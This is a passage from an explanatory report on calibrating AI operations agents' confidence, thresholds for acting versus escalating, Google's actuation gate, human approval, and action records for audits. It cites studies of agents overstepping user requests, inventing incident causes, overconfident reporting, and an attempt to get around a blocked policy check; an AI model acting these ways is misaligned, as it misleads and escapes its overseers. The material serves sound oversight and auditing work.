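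Li and colleagues call their method SuffiCE. They take problems with known answers and make several versions of each, showing different parts of the evidence. The model answers each version ten times, and the share of correct answers becomes the target, p. They then ask the model to choose between A, to answer now, and S, to seek more information. The confidence c is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and S. Training adjusts the model to reduce

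−p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c),

which is lowest when c equals p.

In tests of four models on medical diagnosis and on questions that require linking several facts, SuffiCE lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16, compared with the same A-or-S figure before training.

In one medical case, the trained Qwen3.5-9B was much more confident when the evidence was decisive than when it was only suggestive. A newborn's X-ray pointed to a blocked bowel, but only a biopsy could confirm the cause, Hirschsprung disease. With the history and X-ray, the model gave the right diagnosis in four of ten attempts. Its confidence was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after. With the biopsy added, it was right every time, and the trained model's confidence rose to 0.97.

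Li and colleagues also found that, before training, a model's confidence could rise with any relevant evidence, even when that evidence wasn't enough to answer the question. On questions that needed three paragraphs in sequence, a model given only the first two was right 6% of the time. Its confidence was 0.71 before training and 0.16 after.

A team could try the same method on recorded incidents by hiding the traces in one version and the deployment history in another. Testing 100 incidents, with five versions each and ten runs per version, would require 5,000 investigations. The team wouldn't need to retrain the agent, however. Li and colleagues trained a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, to predict how often Kimi K2.6 would be right. By Brier score, Qwen3.8-27B did at least as well as Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own success.

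The trained model can assess only the evidence it is given, so an incomplete change history could still mislead it, though it might learn that diagnoses based on such histories are often wrong. Having the change history system indicate when there are more pages would be more reliable.

### Recalibrating from resolved incidents

The easiest method keeps the agent unchanged and replaces each confidence figure with the share of past diagnoses given that figure that were correct. In the invented record of 100 diagnoses, engineers would see 0.65 instead of 0.9 and 0.50 instead of 0.6, which reduces the ECE to zero.

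If the team tests the replacement figures on the same diagnoses it used to calculate them, the ECE will always be zero. On new incidents, the figures would be wrong by about five percentage points on average even if nothing had changed, because they come from samples of only 60 and 40 diagnoses. The team should therefore set aside some later incidents for testing.

The agent may also give a figure that isn't in the record. Platt scaling, a standard method, handles this by fitting a smooth curve:

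log-odds of the new figure = a × log-odds of the stated figure + b.

Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the invented record, a is about 0.35 and b about −0.14, so a stated 0.75 would become 0.56. The curve is a guess between the known points, so the team should check it at 0.75 once the agent has used that figure often enough.

Recalibration doesn't improve discrimination here because the new figures keep the diagnoses in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.57. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on real hospital cases. For Kimi K2.6, Platt scaling reduced the Brier score from 0.219 to 0.124 but left the AUROC at 0.686, while SuffiCE raised the AUROC to 0.844. Replacing the figures can improve the order only if the original order was partly wrong, for example if the agent had been right more often when it stated 0.6 than when it stated 0.9.

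To improve discrimination, the team has to add information. For example, it could replace 0.9 with one figure for familiar faults and another for unfamiliar ones.

| Stated confidence | Kind of fault | Right | New figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Familiar | 34 of 40 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | Unfamiliar | 5 of 20 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Any | 20 of 40 | 0.50 |

On the same record, this raises AUROC from 0.57 to 0.76 and lowers the Brier score to 0.189. An engineer would now see that some of the diagnoses at 0.9 deserve less trust than those at 0.6. But only 5 of the 20 diagnoses of unfamiliar faults were right, so the true accuracy for such faults could plausibly be from 11% to 47%. The team also needs a way to recognise an unfamiliar fault before anyone knows its cause. One option is to check, as LM-PACE does, whether past incidents provide enough evidence.

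### When the agent or the incidents change

The main objection to recalibration is that a team fits it to one agent and one mix of incidents, and both will change. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) studied a related problem with a separate program that watches a coding agent at work and predicts whether it will succeed, so that a team can stop a run early. The predictor makes a decision once its calibrated confidence in success or failure reaches 0.95. Cao used 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, and tested the predictor on agents it had not seen in training.

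Most of the errors were small. Cao trained the predictor on eight agents, tested it on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. After a correction for each agent's overall success rate, the median difference in calibration error between the two unseen agents was 1.8 percentage points for predictions of success and 3.9 for predictions of failure. Neither difference met the criterion for a widespread problem that Cao had set in advance.

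Two larger errors persisted after the correction. When the predictor was about 97% confident that GPT-5 mini would succeed, the model succeeded in only 78% of 235 runs, and the correction still left the predictor overconfident by about 14 points. The predictor was also overconfident by about 11 points when it predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. For GPT-5 mini, raising the confidence threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased the overconfidence from 11 to 17 points.

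Cao could not confirm either error on a second benchmark. The predictor never became confident enough to predict success for GPT-5 mini there, and the estimate for Opus was too imprecise to be useful. Even so, the results suggest a predictor can work well for most new agents and badly for a few. Cao recommends checking the predictor's calibration on each new agent before relying on it.

A mapping that corrects stated confidence may be more fragile than Cao's predictor because it depends on how a particular model uses numbers. Li and colleagues found that, with the same A-or-S prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three of their datasets before training, while Qwen3.8-27B was underconfident on all three. A mapping that lowers the first model's figures would make the second model's underconfidence worse.

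New kinds of incident can also make confidence figures inaccurate. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained HTC on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied it to HLE, its ECE was 0.504, compared with 0.031 when they trained it on HLE. Its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.645 and 0.644, so the order of the figures was as good and a new mapping could have corrected them. When they moved a calibrator from SimpleQA to GPQA, AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629, which a new mapping could not restore.

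Sometimes only the agent's overall success rate changes, while its right and wrong diagnoses still receive the same spread of figures as before. The team can then adjust the old mapping with the correction that Cao used:

new odds = old odds × (new overall odds of being right / old overall odds).

If the overall share of correct diagnoses falls from 59% to 45%, the correction lowers the 0.65 that replaced the agent's 0.9 to 0.51. The team needs a labelled sample to estimate the new share, but a smaller one than it would need to measure accuracy again at every confidence level. Cao used the correction only to find out how much of the error came from changes in success rates, and did not test it as a way to fix the confidence figures.

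After a change, a team should re-test whatever the change could have affected.

| Change | What to re-test |
| --- | --- |
| New model, or new instructions for stating confidence | Which figures the agent uses, the share right at each, and AUROC |
| New tools or playbooks | The same measures, especially for the incidents they cover |
| New service or kind of fault | The share right at each figure for those incidents alone |
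| New rule for what counts as correct | Old diagnoses, labelled again under the new rule |

The first check is to see which confidence figures a new model outputs, which requires no labels. If it outputs 0.95 for most diagnoses, the hypothetical team has no record for that figure, so its mapping for 0.9 and 0.6 is of little use.

For the other checks, the team can run the new agent on recorded incidents with known causes before deploying it. The team should leave out incidents that engineers used to write the agent's playbooks, since the agent would have an unfair advantage on them. It also needs enough cases. If the agent's true accuracy on diagnoses given 0.9 confidence had fallen from 65% to 50%, the team would need about 80 such diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. A rare kind of fault may never produce that many.

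## When confidence is enough for an agent to act

An agent needs more than an accurate confidence figure to decide whether to act, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. Needlessly restarting a program may interrupt it for a few seconds, while needlessly deleting a database may destroy a company's records. The risk of an action also changes with circumstances. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell (taking a group of servers out of use and sending its traffic elsewhere), which may be low-risk on a normal day but high-risk when the region is at its busiest.

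The relevant probability is also the chance that the action is right, which can differ from the chance that the diagnosis is right, as with C-118.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose an agent can either act or hand the incident to a person. Let p be the probability that its action is right. Compared with asking the person, a right action saves B and a wrong one costs C, so the expected gain from acting is

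pB − (1 − p)C.

Acting is better than asking when this is positive, which means pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (B + C).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. It is 0.5 if the harm from a wrong action equals the benefit of a right one, and 0.9 if the harm is nine times the benefit.

The rule is an old one. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, credits it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out when a pattern recognition program should decline to answer. Ravikumar writes the threshold in terms of rewards R for each outcome:

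p* = (R_abstain − R_incorrect) / (R_correct − R_incorrect).

Setting these to 0 for asking, B for a right action and −C for a wrong one gives C/(B + C) again.

In the invented incident, suppose an engineer would have needed 20 minutes longer than the agent to make the same repair, so B is 20 minutes of outage. A wrong action would have added 60 minutes, because someone would have had to notice it, reverse it and start again. The threshold is 60/80 = 0.75, and the agent's stated confidence of 0.9 is above it.

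| True chance that the action is right | Average result of acting |
| --- | --- |
| 0.90, as stated | 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 60 = 12 minutes saved |
| 0.65, as observed | 0.65 × 20 − 0.35 × 60 = 8 minutes lost |

The 0.65 comes from an invented record of 100 diagnoses by the agent, and using it here assumes that an action is right exactly when the diagnosis behind it is right. A team that believed the 0.9 would expect to save 12 hours of outage over the 60 diagnoses given at that confidence, but would instead lose 8.

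Recalibration would prevent that loss but save no time, because the corrected figures of 0.65 and 0.50 are both below 0.75 and the agent would never act. Separating familiar faults from unfamiliar ones works better. The agent was right on 34 of the 40 familiar faults at 0.9 confidence, so acting only on those would have saved 34 × 20 − 6 × 60 = 320 minutes. The team still has reason to be cautious, because with 40 cases the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%, which includes rates below the 75% threshold.

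The threshold can also change which agent is best to use. Ravikumar rescored published results for eight older models on SimpleQA. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, but it came sixth when a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained. Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions, ranked above it. A model that never answered would have beaten all eight, because each answered fewer than half of its attempted questions correctly.

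### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses a known average for C, which works poorly for irreversible harm. If a wrong action would do as much harm as 10,000 minutes of outage, about a week, the threshold rises to 0.998. A team would need roughly 1,500 successes in a row to be 95% confident that its agent was that reliable. For an action such as deleting data, it makes more sense to require a person's approval at any confidence level.

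Correlated errors matter when an agent acts in many places at once. Suppose it makes the same kind of repair on ten services and is right 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, all ten repairs will almost never be wrong together. If the repairs all depend on one incomplete change history, all ten could be wrong one time in ten. Both cases average one wrong repair, but a company that can survive one broken service may not survive ten.

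B increases with the extra time the engineer would need compared with the agent. At three in the morning, the engineer may need 40 minutes longer instead of 20, which lowers the threshold to 60/100 = 0.6. If the engineer is already working on the incident and would need only 5 minutes longer, the threshold rises to 0.92. A fixed threshold would be too strict in the first case and too lax in the second.

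The agent may also be able to gather more evidence before it acts or asks. Suppose a one-minute check would show for certain whether the action is right, so the agent could act if it is and ask if it isn't. With a 0.65 chance of being right, the average saving is 0.65 × 20 − 1 = 12 minutes, compared with a loss of 8 minutes from acting immediately. Even when the true chance is 0.9, the check raises the average saving from 12 minutes to 17. Real checks are less conclusive, but an agent that only compares its confidence with a threshold will never consider one.

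A person can also step in partway through a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that places confirmation requests where they minimise the expected time spent checking, correcting and redoing work. In a test with 48 people supervising agents on multi-step tasks, this placement cut completion time by 13.5% compared with asking for confirmation only at the end.

### Google's gate between diagnosis and action

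AI Operator, Google's agent for production alerts, cannot carry out its own repairs. It sends each proposed action to a separate system, the Actuation Agent, which offers a limited catalogue of repair tools and turns the request into a specific plan. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, the plan then goes through several checks:

- A dry run predicts what the action would do, and how much of the system it would affect, without changing anything.
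- A justification check confirms that the action is aimed at an open incident.
- A concurrency check looks for other actions under way at the same time.
- A risk assessment considers current conditions, such as deployments in progress, other incidents and the time of day.

If the agent asks to act alone (L3) and the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, the Actuation Agent downgrades the request to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it. The repair tools also have their own limits. For example, the cell-draining tool checks that enough capacity remains elsewhere, whether an agent or a person is using it. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

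Google requires its agents to log their stated confidence, but the checks that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe don't include it. Instead, an agent earns L3 for a particular kind of incident by succeeding often enough when Google compares its actions with human-verified answers. In the formula, Google estimates p from the agent's record and uses the gate to look for signs that C is unusually high. Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires or explain how it calculates the risk score.

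Some systems do rely on confidence. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a built-in policy under which an agent escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold. Judging by Google's description, its gate would differ from such a rule in cases like these:

| Proposed action | Act if confidence is at least 0.75 | Google's gate |
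| --- | --- | --- |
| Drain a cell at a quiet hour, confidence 0.9 | Acts | Probably acts |
| Drain the same cell at peak load, confidence 0.9 | Acts | Asks an engineer |
| Restart one program at a quiet hour, confidence 0.6 | Asks | Acts if the agent has L3 for such incidents |
| Undo a harmless change that didn't cause the incident, confidence 0.9 | Acts | Probably acts |

The last row shows a weakness they share. The justification check confirms that an incident exists, but not that the action addresses its cause. In the invented case, the incident was open, and a dry run would have shown the connections going from 5 back to 50. The gate would probably have let the agent proceed without anyone learning about D-42, unless D-42 was still rolling out and raised the risk score.

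The decision to act can also depend on both confidence and risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, favoured sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a reviewer. A common design described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, without using confidence. It blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the safest and sends the rest to a person.

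Any such design depends on sorting actions correctly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model classify 120 tools by their consequences, from their descriptions alone. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the bans failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered.

### Why one low number isn't enough

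When an agent's confidence is below the threshold, what it should do instead of acting depends on why it is uncertain. In the invented incident, an agent with 0.5 confidence should ask which of two checkout pages the alarm refers to if it doesn't know, and request access if it can't read part of the change history. If the telemetry for the crucial minute doesn't exist, it should stop and report that the evidence is inconclusive.

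Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, tested whether a model can tell such situations apart. The test has 32 tasks in eight families, one of which is diagnosing a failure from logs. In each family, small edits to a request change what the model should do. In the sales family, for example, the model has a table of gross and net revenue for three quarters:

- Asked for second-quarter net revenue, it should answer.
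- Asked for second-quarter "revenue", it should ask which kind.
- Asked to edit a spreadsheet it cannot open, it should request access.
- Asked for fourth-quarter revenue from the table alone, it should decline.

The model should not have answered 24 of the 32 tasks.

| Instructions to the model | Answered anyway | Chose the right alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be a helpful assistant | 10 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
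| Choose one of the four responses | 2 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Choose one of the four and state a confidence | 0 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Complete a four-part checklist, then choose | 2 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Stating a confidence stopped the model from answering when it shouldn't, but the model then tended to decline even when it should have asked a question or requested access. Unlu concludes that agents need named categories instead of a confidence score. But the model that stated a confidence had the same four categories to choose from, so the results suggest that giving a number made it overlook why it was uncertain.

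This is a small test of one model, which worked in a session that also contained the correct answers. Unlu treats the results for the structured instructions as upper limits. An operations team could run a better version of the test by hiding different parts of the evidence in recorded incidents and checking whether the agent responds correctly to each gap.

An agent also needs a way to report that it has no answer. When Unlu removed the option to decline, along with the checklist question about evidence, the model answered 9 of the 24 tasks instead of 2. Dalal and colleagues similarly saw agents invent causes for incidents that didn't exist. Their company's software could return "no active root cause", which gave an agent grounds for reporting that nothing was wrong.

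Ravikumar distinguishes between an agent declining to act because it is unsure and refusing because a rule forbids the action. An agent may be 99% sure that deleting a database would free the disk space it needs and still have to refuse. A team that counted such refusals as signs of low confidence would misjudge the agent's calibration.

### Whether human approval corrects overconfidence

The threshold formula compares acting with handing the incident to a person who investigates it. Approving an agent's proposed repair is a different and much quicker task, and the person may approve a wrong one. If an engineer approves every right action and a fraction w of the wrong ones, and the review takes no time, the average saving is

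pB − (1 − p)wC.

With the observed p of 0.65, this is 13 − 21w minutes. An approval step turns the loss into a gain only if the engineer approves fewer than 62% of the wrong actions. The controlled studies below can only suggest whether engineers can do so while looking at a confidence of 0.9, because they tested other people on other tasks.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify cities from photographs. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. With the calibrated AI (70%), participants' accuracy improved by 11.9 percentage points. With the overconfident AI (80%), it improved by only 7.2 points, and the rate of adopting bad advice rose from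 28% to 41%. Only 26% of that group noticed that the AI was overconfident.

In a second experiment, another 126 people were told about the miscalibration and given feedback during practice. This raised the share who recognised the overconfidence to 74%, but participants then rejected more of the AI's correct advice, and their overall results did not improve. The AI in these experiments was overconfident by 10 points, compared with 25 for the agent in the invented record.

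People can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if conditions are good. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right, based only on its stated confidence, and told them the answer after each of 50 trials. People with an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers.

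The task was easier than an on-call engineer's in two ways. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, so participants only had to learn how much confidence was enough to trust an answer. The invented agent's AUROC of 0.57 is little better than chance, so an engineer could hardly learn a useful threshold. Participants also received immediate and reliable feedback, while an engineer may never find out that a plausible diagnosis was wrong.

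Calibrating the figures before people see them may not be enough either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people predictions about rain and loan repayments and asked how they would act. Calibration alone did not make decisions follow the predictions closely enough, but decisions followed them significantly better when the researchers also adjusted the figures for how people perceive probabilities. Under the researchers' formula, people treat a stated 90% as roughly 79%. A team that adjusted its displays this way would need to keep the original figures for any automatic threshold.

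A low confidence score may also affect people's decisions more than a high one. In a test of decision support for breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that a low score made participants less likely to agree with the AI (β = −0.19) and slightly slower (β = 0.13). A high score had no significant effect on agreement or speed. If engineers react similarly, an agent that nearly always reports 0.95 will rarely prompt them to look more closely. However, in an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI was more certain (partial η² = 0.12, a moderate effect).

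Explanations don't reliably help people spot mistakes. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of a difficult task right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy. They had been told the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would probably have done better by always accepting its answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in an AI's answers without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

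The content of an explanation seems to matter more than its length. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. An operations agent could do the equivalent by linking each claim to the log line or metric behind it, which an engineer can check.

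Requiring human approval doesn't reliably stop an agent from overstepping. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve or reject every action still allowed 96 of 238 excessive ones, or 40%. A second group had to review only the 10 actions that an automatic reviewer had flagged, and it allowed 46% of the excessive ones. Too many requests can't be the whole reason people allowed them. Many of the excessive actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, looked helpful, and a wrong repair can look just as helpful.

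Reviewers may also not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A dry run like Google's could help with unclear requests like these if the engineer sees the predicted effects.

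### Google's test with on-call engineers

The closest evidence from real incidents is Google's A/B test of Incident Hypothesis, a tool that gives engineers a lead to check. It shortened the mean time to mitigate by 10%, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish no sample size or margin of error. Engineers still make the repair themselves, so the test cannot show whether letting an agent act is safe.

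The average also doesn't show what happens when the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose that right hypotheses shorten incidents by 20%, wrong ones lengthen them by 30%, and four in five are right. If the incidents would otherwise have taken equally long, the average incident is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10% shorter. The same 10% could come from a tool whose wrong hypotheses do no harm because engineers quickly discard them. A team deciding whether to show engineers a low-confidence hypothesis needs to know whether wrong hypotheses lengthen incidents.

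Google could measure how much time engineers lose to wrong hypotheses by generating a hypothesis for every incident and showing it to engineers in only half of them. Experts would later judge all the hypotheses without knowing which ones engineers had seen, and Google would compare the incidents with wrong hypotheses across the two halves. If Google also recorded the tool's confidence, it could check whether engineers lose more time when a wrong hypothesis comes with high confidence.

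## What must be recorded to reconstruct an action

Some of an agent's repairs will be wrong, including some that an engineer approved, and someone will have to find out how they came about. That person will work mainly from the action record, which stores what the agent saw, decided and did. This record is separate from the system logs that the agent reads. In the invented incident, a log from the payments service might show the number of database connections rising from 5 to 50 at 14:12, but it wouldn't show why the agent undid C-118.

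Reconstruction means establishing from the action record what happened and what led to it. An investigator must answer four questions, each of which needs different data.

| Question | Fields needed |
| --- | --- |
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call with its arguments, time and reply, and a later measurement of its effect |
| On whose authority? | The identities of the agent and any approver; the rule that allowed the action, its version and who adopted it; the outcome of each policy check, including refusals |
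| On what information? | The versions of the model, its instructions and its configuration; every message exactly as the model received it |
| Why this action and not another? | Hypotheses kept and rejected, stated confidence, and links from each step to its inputs |

The ticket in the invented incident listed a cause, a confidence figure and an action. An investigator with only the ticket would know roughly what the agent did, but not which rule allowed it, which changes the agent had seen or which other causes it had considered.

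### Why a list of tool calls isn't enough

A tool's reply can differ from what the tool actually did. A rollback command may report success before the change has reached every server, or it may time out after making the change. The record therefore needs both the reply and a later measurement of the system.

If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the change history records the engineer's name, and nobody can later tell which of them made a change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google's agents must have their own identities, and that a complete, immutable record must link every autonomous action to one of those identities. When a person approves an action, the record should also include what the approval screen displayed, because an engineer who saw only a command may not have known its effects. At L3, a rule authorizes actions and nobody approves them individually, so an investigator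 needs the version of the rule in force at the time and the name of whoever adopted it.

The information behind a decision is harder to record correctly because it can change on its way to the model. A database may hold 40 matching entries, a tool may return 20 of them, and the harness may reduce those 20 to a summary. Only the summary shows what the model had to work with. The harness may also drop old messages from a long investigation to make room for new ones. An agent can therefore read about a change at step 4 and no longer have it in its context at step 40, when it picks a repair. The record shows this only if it lists the messages in the context at each model call.

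Google's AI Operator can start specialised sub-agents to analyse part of a problem, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe. If a sub-agent returns only a summary, the main agent doesn't receive the underlying data, so the record has to distinguish the data the sub-agent examined from the summary it returned.

The hypotheses, reasons and confidence in the record are mostly the model's own statements, which may not reflect what determined its choice. The surrounding software should record everything else itself, so that the rest of the record doesn't depend on the model's reporting.

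Even a design meant for accountability can omit much of this. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an "action audit trail" as a reusable software pattern. The pattern is meant to record, among other things, the parameters of each tool call, the request that triggered the call and the agent's chain of reasoning. The sample code, however, stores only the time, the session, the function name, whether the call was starting or had failed, and the error text for a failure. The code is only an illustration, but a team that copied it could see from the record that its agent had called an undo function, but not which change the agent had undone.

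### An action record for the invented incident

Here is a short action record for the invented incident, with some invented details added to the original timeline. It begins with what stayed the same throughout the investigation.

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Agent | Account ops-agent-3, software version 2.4 |
| Model | Exact version name, temperature 0.2 |
| Instructions | Prompt version 41, playbook "slow service" |
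| Authority | Rule R-7, version 3, adopted by the head of operations: the agent may undo configuration changes without approval |

The steps follow. The last column lists the earlier steps whose content the model, or the program running that step, had as input.

| Step | Time | Event | Content | Inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14:05 | Alarm reaches the model | Checkout latency above its limit | None |
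| 2 | 14:06 | Metrics query: customer requests to the shop since 13:30 | No change | 1 |
| 3 | 14:07 | Metrics query: payments database connections | 5 of 5 in use, requests waiting | 1–2 |
| 4 | 14:09 | Change history query: all services since 13:00 | 20 changes, oldest first, ending with C-118 at 14:02 | 1–3 |
| 5 | 14:11 | Diagnosis | C-118, confidence 0.9. Rejected: a surge in customers | 1–4 |
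| 6 | 14:12 | Policy check on "undo C-118" | Allowed by R-7, no approval needed | 5 |
| 7 | 14:12 | Tool call: undo C-118 | Success, connections now 50 | 5–6 |
| 8 | 14:14 | Automatic check of checkout latency | Back to normal | 7 |

In a real record, step 4 would contain the full text of all 20 changes. An investigator who compared them with the complete change history would find D-42 missing, although it happened at 14:03 and the agent had asked for all changes since 13:00. No other step mentions D-42, so the agent chose C-118 without seeing it.

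The investigator would also notice that the agent ruled out a surge in customers because the shop was receiving its usual number of requests, but did not check how many requests the checkout service was sending to payments. D-42 might have raised that number.

Step 4 alone does not establish that the agent never saw D-42. D-42 could have appeared in the playbook or in a message from an engineer, so the investigator has to know that the record contains everything the model received. Consecutive step numbers help because a missing number reveals a gap.

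### What each missing field conceals

Removing one field at a time shows what each contributes.

| Field removed | What the investigator can no longer establish |
| --- | --- |
| Result of step 4 | Whether the agent saw D-42 and dismissed it, or never saw it |
| Arguments of step 2 | Whether the agent measured customer requests or checkout's requests to payments |
| Rejected hypothesis in step 5 | Whether the agent considered any cause other than C-118 |
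| Confidence in step 5 | Whether the case belongs in the agent's track record at 0.9 |
| Version of R-7 | Whether the rule allowed the undo at 14:12, if someone has since changed it |
| Effect in step 7 | Whether the connections were back at 50 before latency recovered |
| Inputs of step 5 | Whether the list of changes was still in the context when the model made its diagnosis |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether the agent now in use is the one that made the diagnosis |

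The result of step 4 is the most damaging record to lose, because it shows whether the agent saw D-42. If the agent saw D-42 and dismissed it, the team should look at how the agent weighs competing changes. If it never saw D-42, the team should make the query fetch every page. A note that the query returned 20 changes would not show which of these happened.

Running the query again could mislead the investigator. Suppose the team has since fixed the change history tool so that it returns every page. The investigator would run the query from step 4, find D-42 in the reply and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it. The investigator needs the stored result to see what the agent received, because the query's arguments show only what it asked for.

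The list of inputs shows that the agent had the customer traffic figures when it named C-118, but not whether those figures affected the diagnosis.

### The five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a general test of whether a record is good enough. It distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. A system is accountable if an auditor can work out whether it followed policy and, if it didn't, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of finding this out.

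An audit should end in a verdict with five parts,

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

where s is the action, c is the context in which it happened, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the person or component responsible, and σ is the protection against someone altering the record. Each part depends on one dimension of auditability, and Nian and colleagues propose two measures for each.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
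| --- | --- | --- |
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the required fields present for each |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide; time from a violation to its detection |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chains recovered |
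| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Strength of protection, from none to digital signatures; cost of checking it |

A system counts as auditable when it meets thresholds that its owner sets for most of these measures. The test leaves out detection speed, chain length and the cost of checking integrity, because they describe how good or expensive an audit is but not whether one is possible.

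The record of the invented incident shows how such a threshold can mislead. It contains five tool calls, counting the automatic latency check. If each needs a time, a tool name, arguments and a result, the record has 20 required fields. Deleting the result of step 4 leaves all five actions in the record and 19 of the 20 fields, or 95%. A team with a 90% threshold would pass that record, although nobody could tell from it whether the agent had seen D-42.

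Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handovers between agents. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that queries customer records and tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, a person approves a reworded version, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy.

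If a record contains no policy check, either no check took place or the system failed to record it. They acknowledge that this problem is unsolved and suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to tell the two cases apart.

#### When a policy becomes undecidable

A check against an incomplete record can have three outcomes: the agent complied, it violated the policy, or nobody can decide. Nian and colleagues state the condition for the last outcome formally. Let F be the set of fields that a policy π requires, and S the set of steps whose fields could help decide it. If some field in F is absent from every step in S, then

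π(L) = ⊥,

where L is the record and ⊥ means undecidable.

Suppose the online shop had a second rule, which required the agent to retrieve every change from the previous ten minutes before undoing one. An auditor with the result of step 4 could establish that the agent broke this rule, because D-42 was nine minutes old and not on the list. If the logging software never stored query results, the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had followed the rule, even with a thousand more events in the same format. The share of policies that can be decided from the record would then be one in two, since R-7 requires only the policy check and the action.

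As Nian and colleagues say, this isn't a deep result, and it nearly follows from the meaning of "required". But a team can use it before anything goes wrong, by listing the fields needed to check each rule and confirming that the software stores them.

The framework is less helpful for explaining why an agent chose one action over another, because no part of the verdict covers this. Without the second rule, the undo of C-118 complied with policy. The chain of responsibility runs from the head of operations through R-7 to the agent and the undo tool. An auditor could complete all five parts of the verdict without learning that D-42 existed.

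#### What recording costs, and what an auditor can recover without it

Recording this much doesn't have to slow an agent down. Nian and colleagues cite results for Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. Aegis stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set but also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and during an outage an error like that could hold up a repair.

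Aegis would have stored the incomplete list of changes in the invented incident. But because it sits between the model and its tools, it can't show what the harness does to a reply afterwards. Nian and colleagues also note that Aegis identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the full chain of people and agents behind the call.

When records are missing, an auditor may still be able to tell from a joint text which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues describe a method, implicit execution tracing, that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, which an auditor with the right key can read. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a test without agent identifiers, its score fell to between 21% and 24%. Nian and colleagues call this result non-trivial because the methods they compared it with scored 4% at most. But if the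 score is simply the share of correct attributions, picking one of four to six agents at random would score 17% to 25%.

The method also has to be in place before the agent runs, and it can show who wrote a text but not what the writer had read. No analysis of the ticket's wording could show whether the agent saw D-42.

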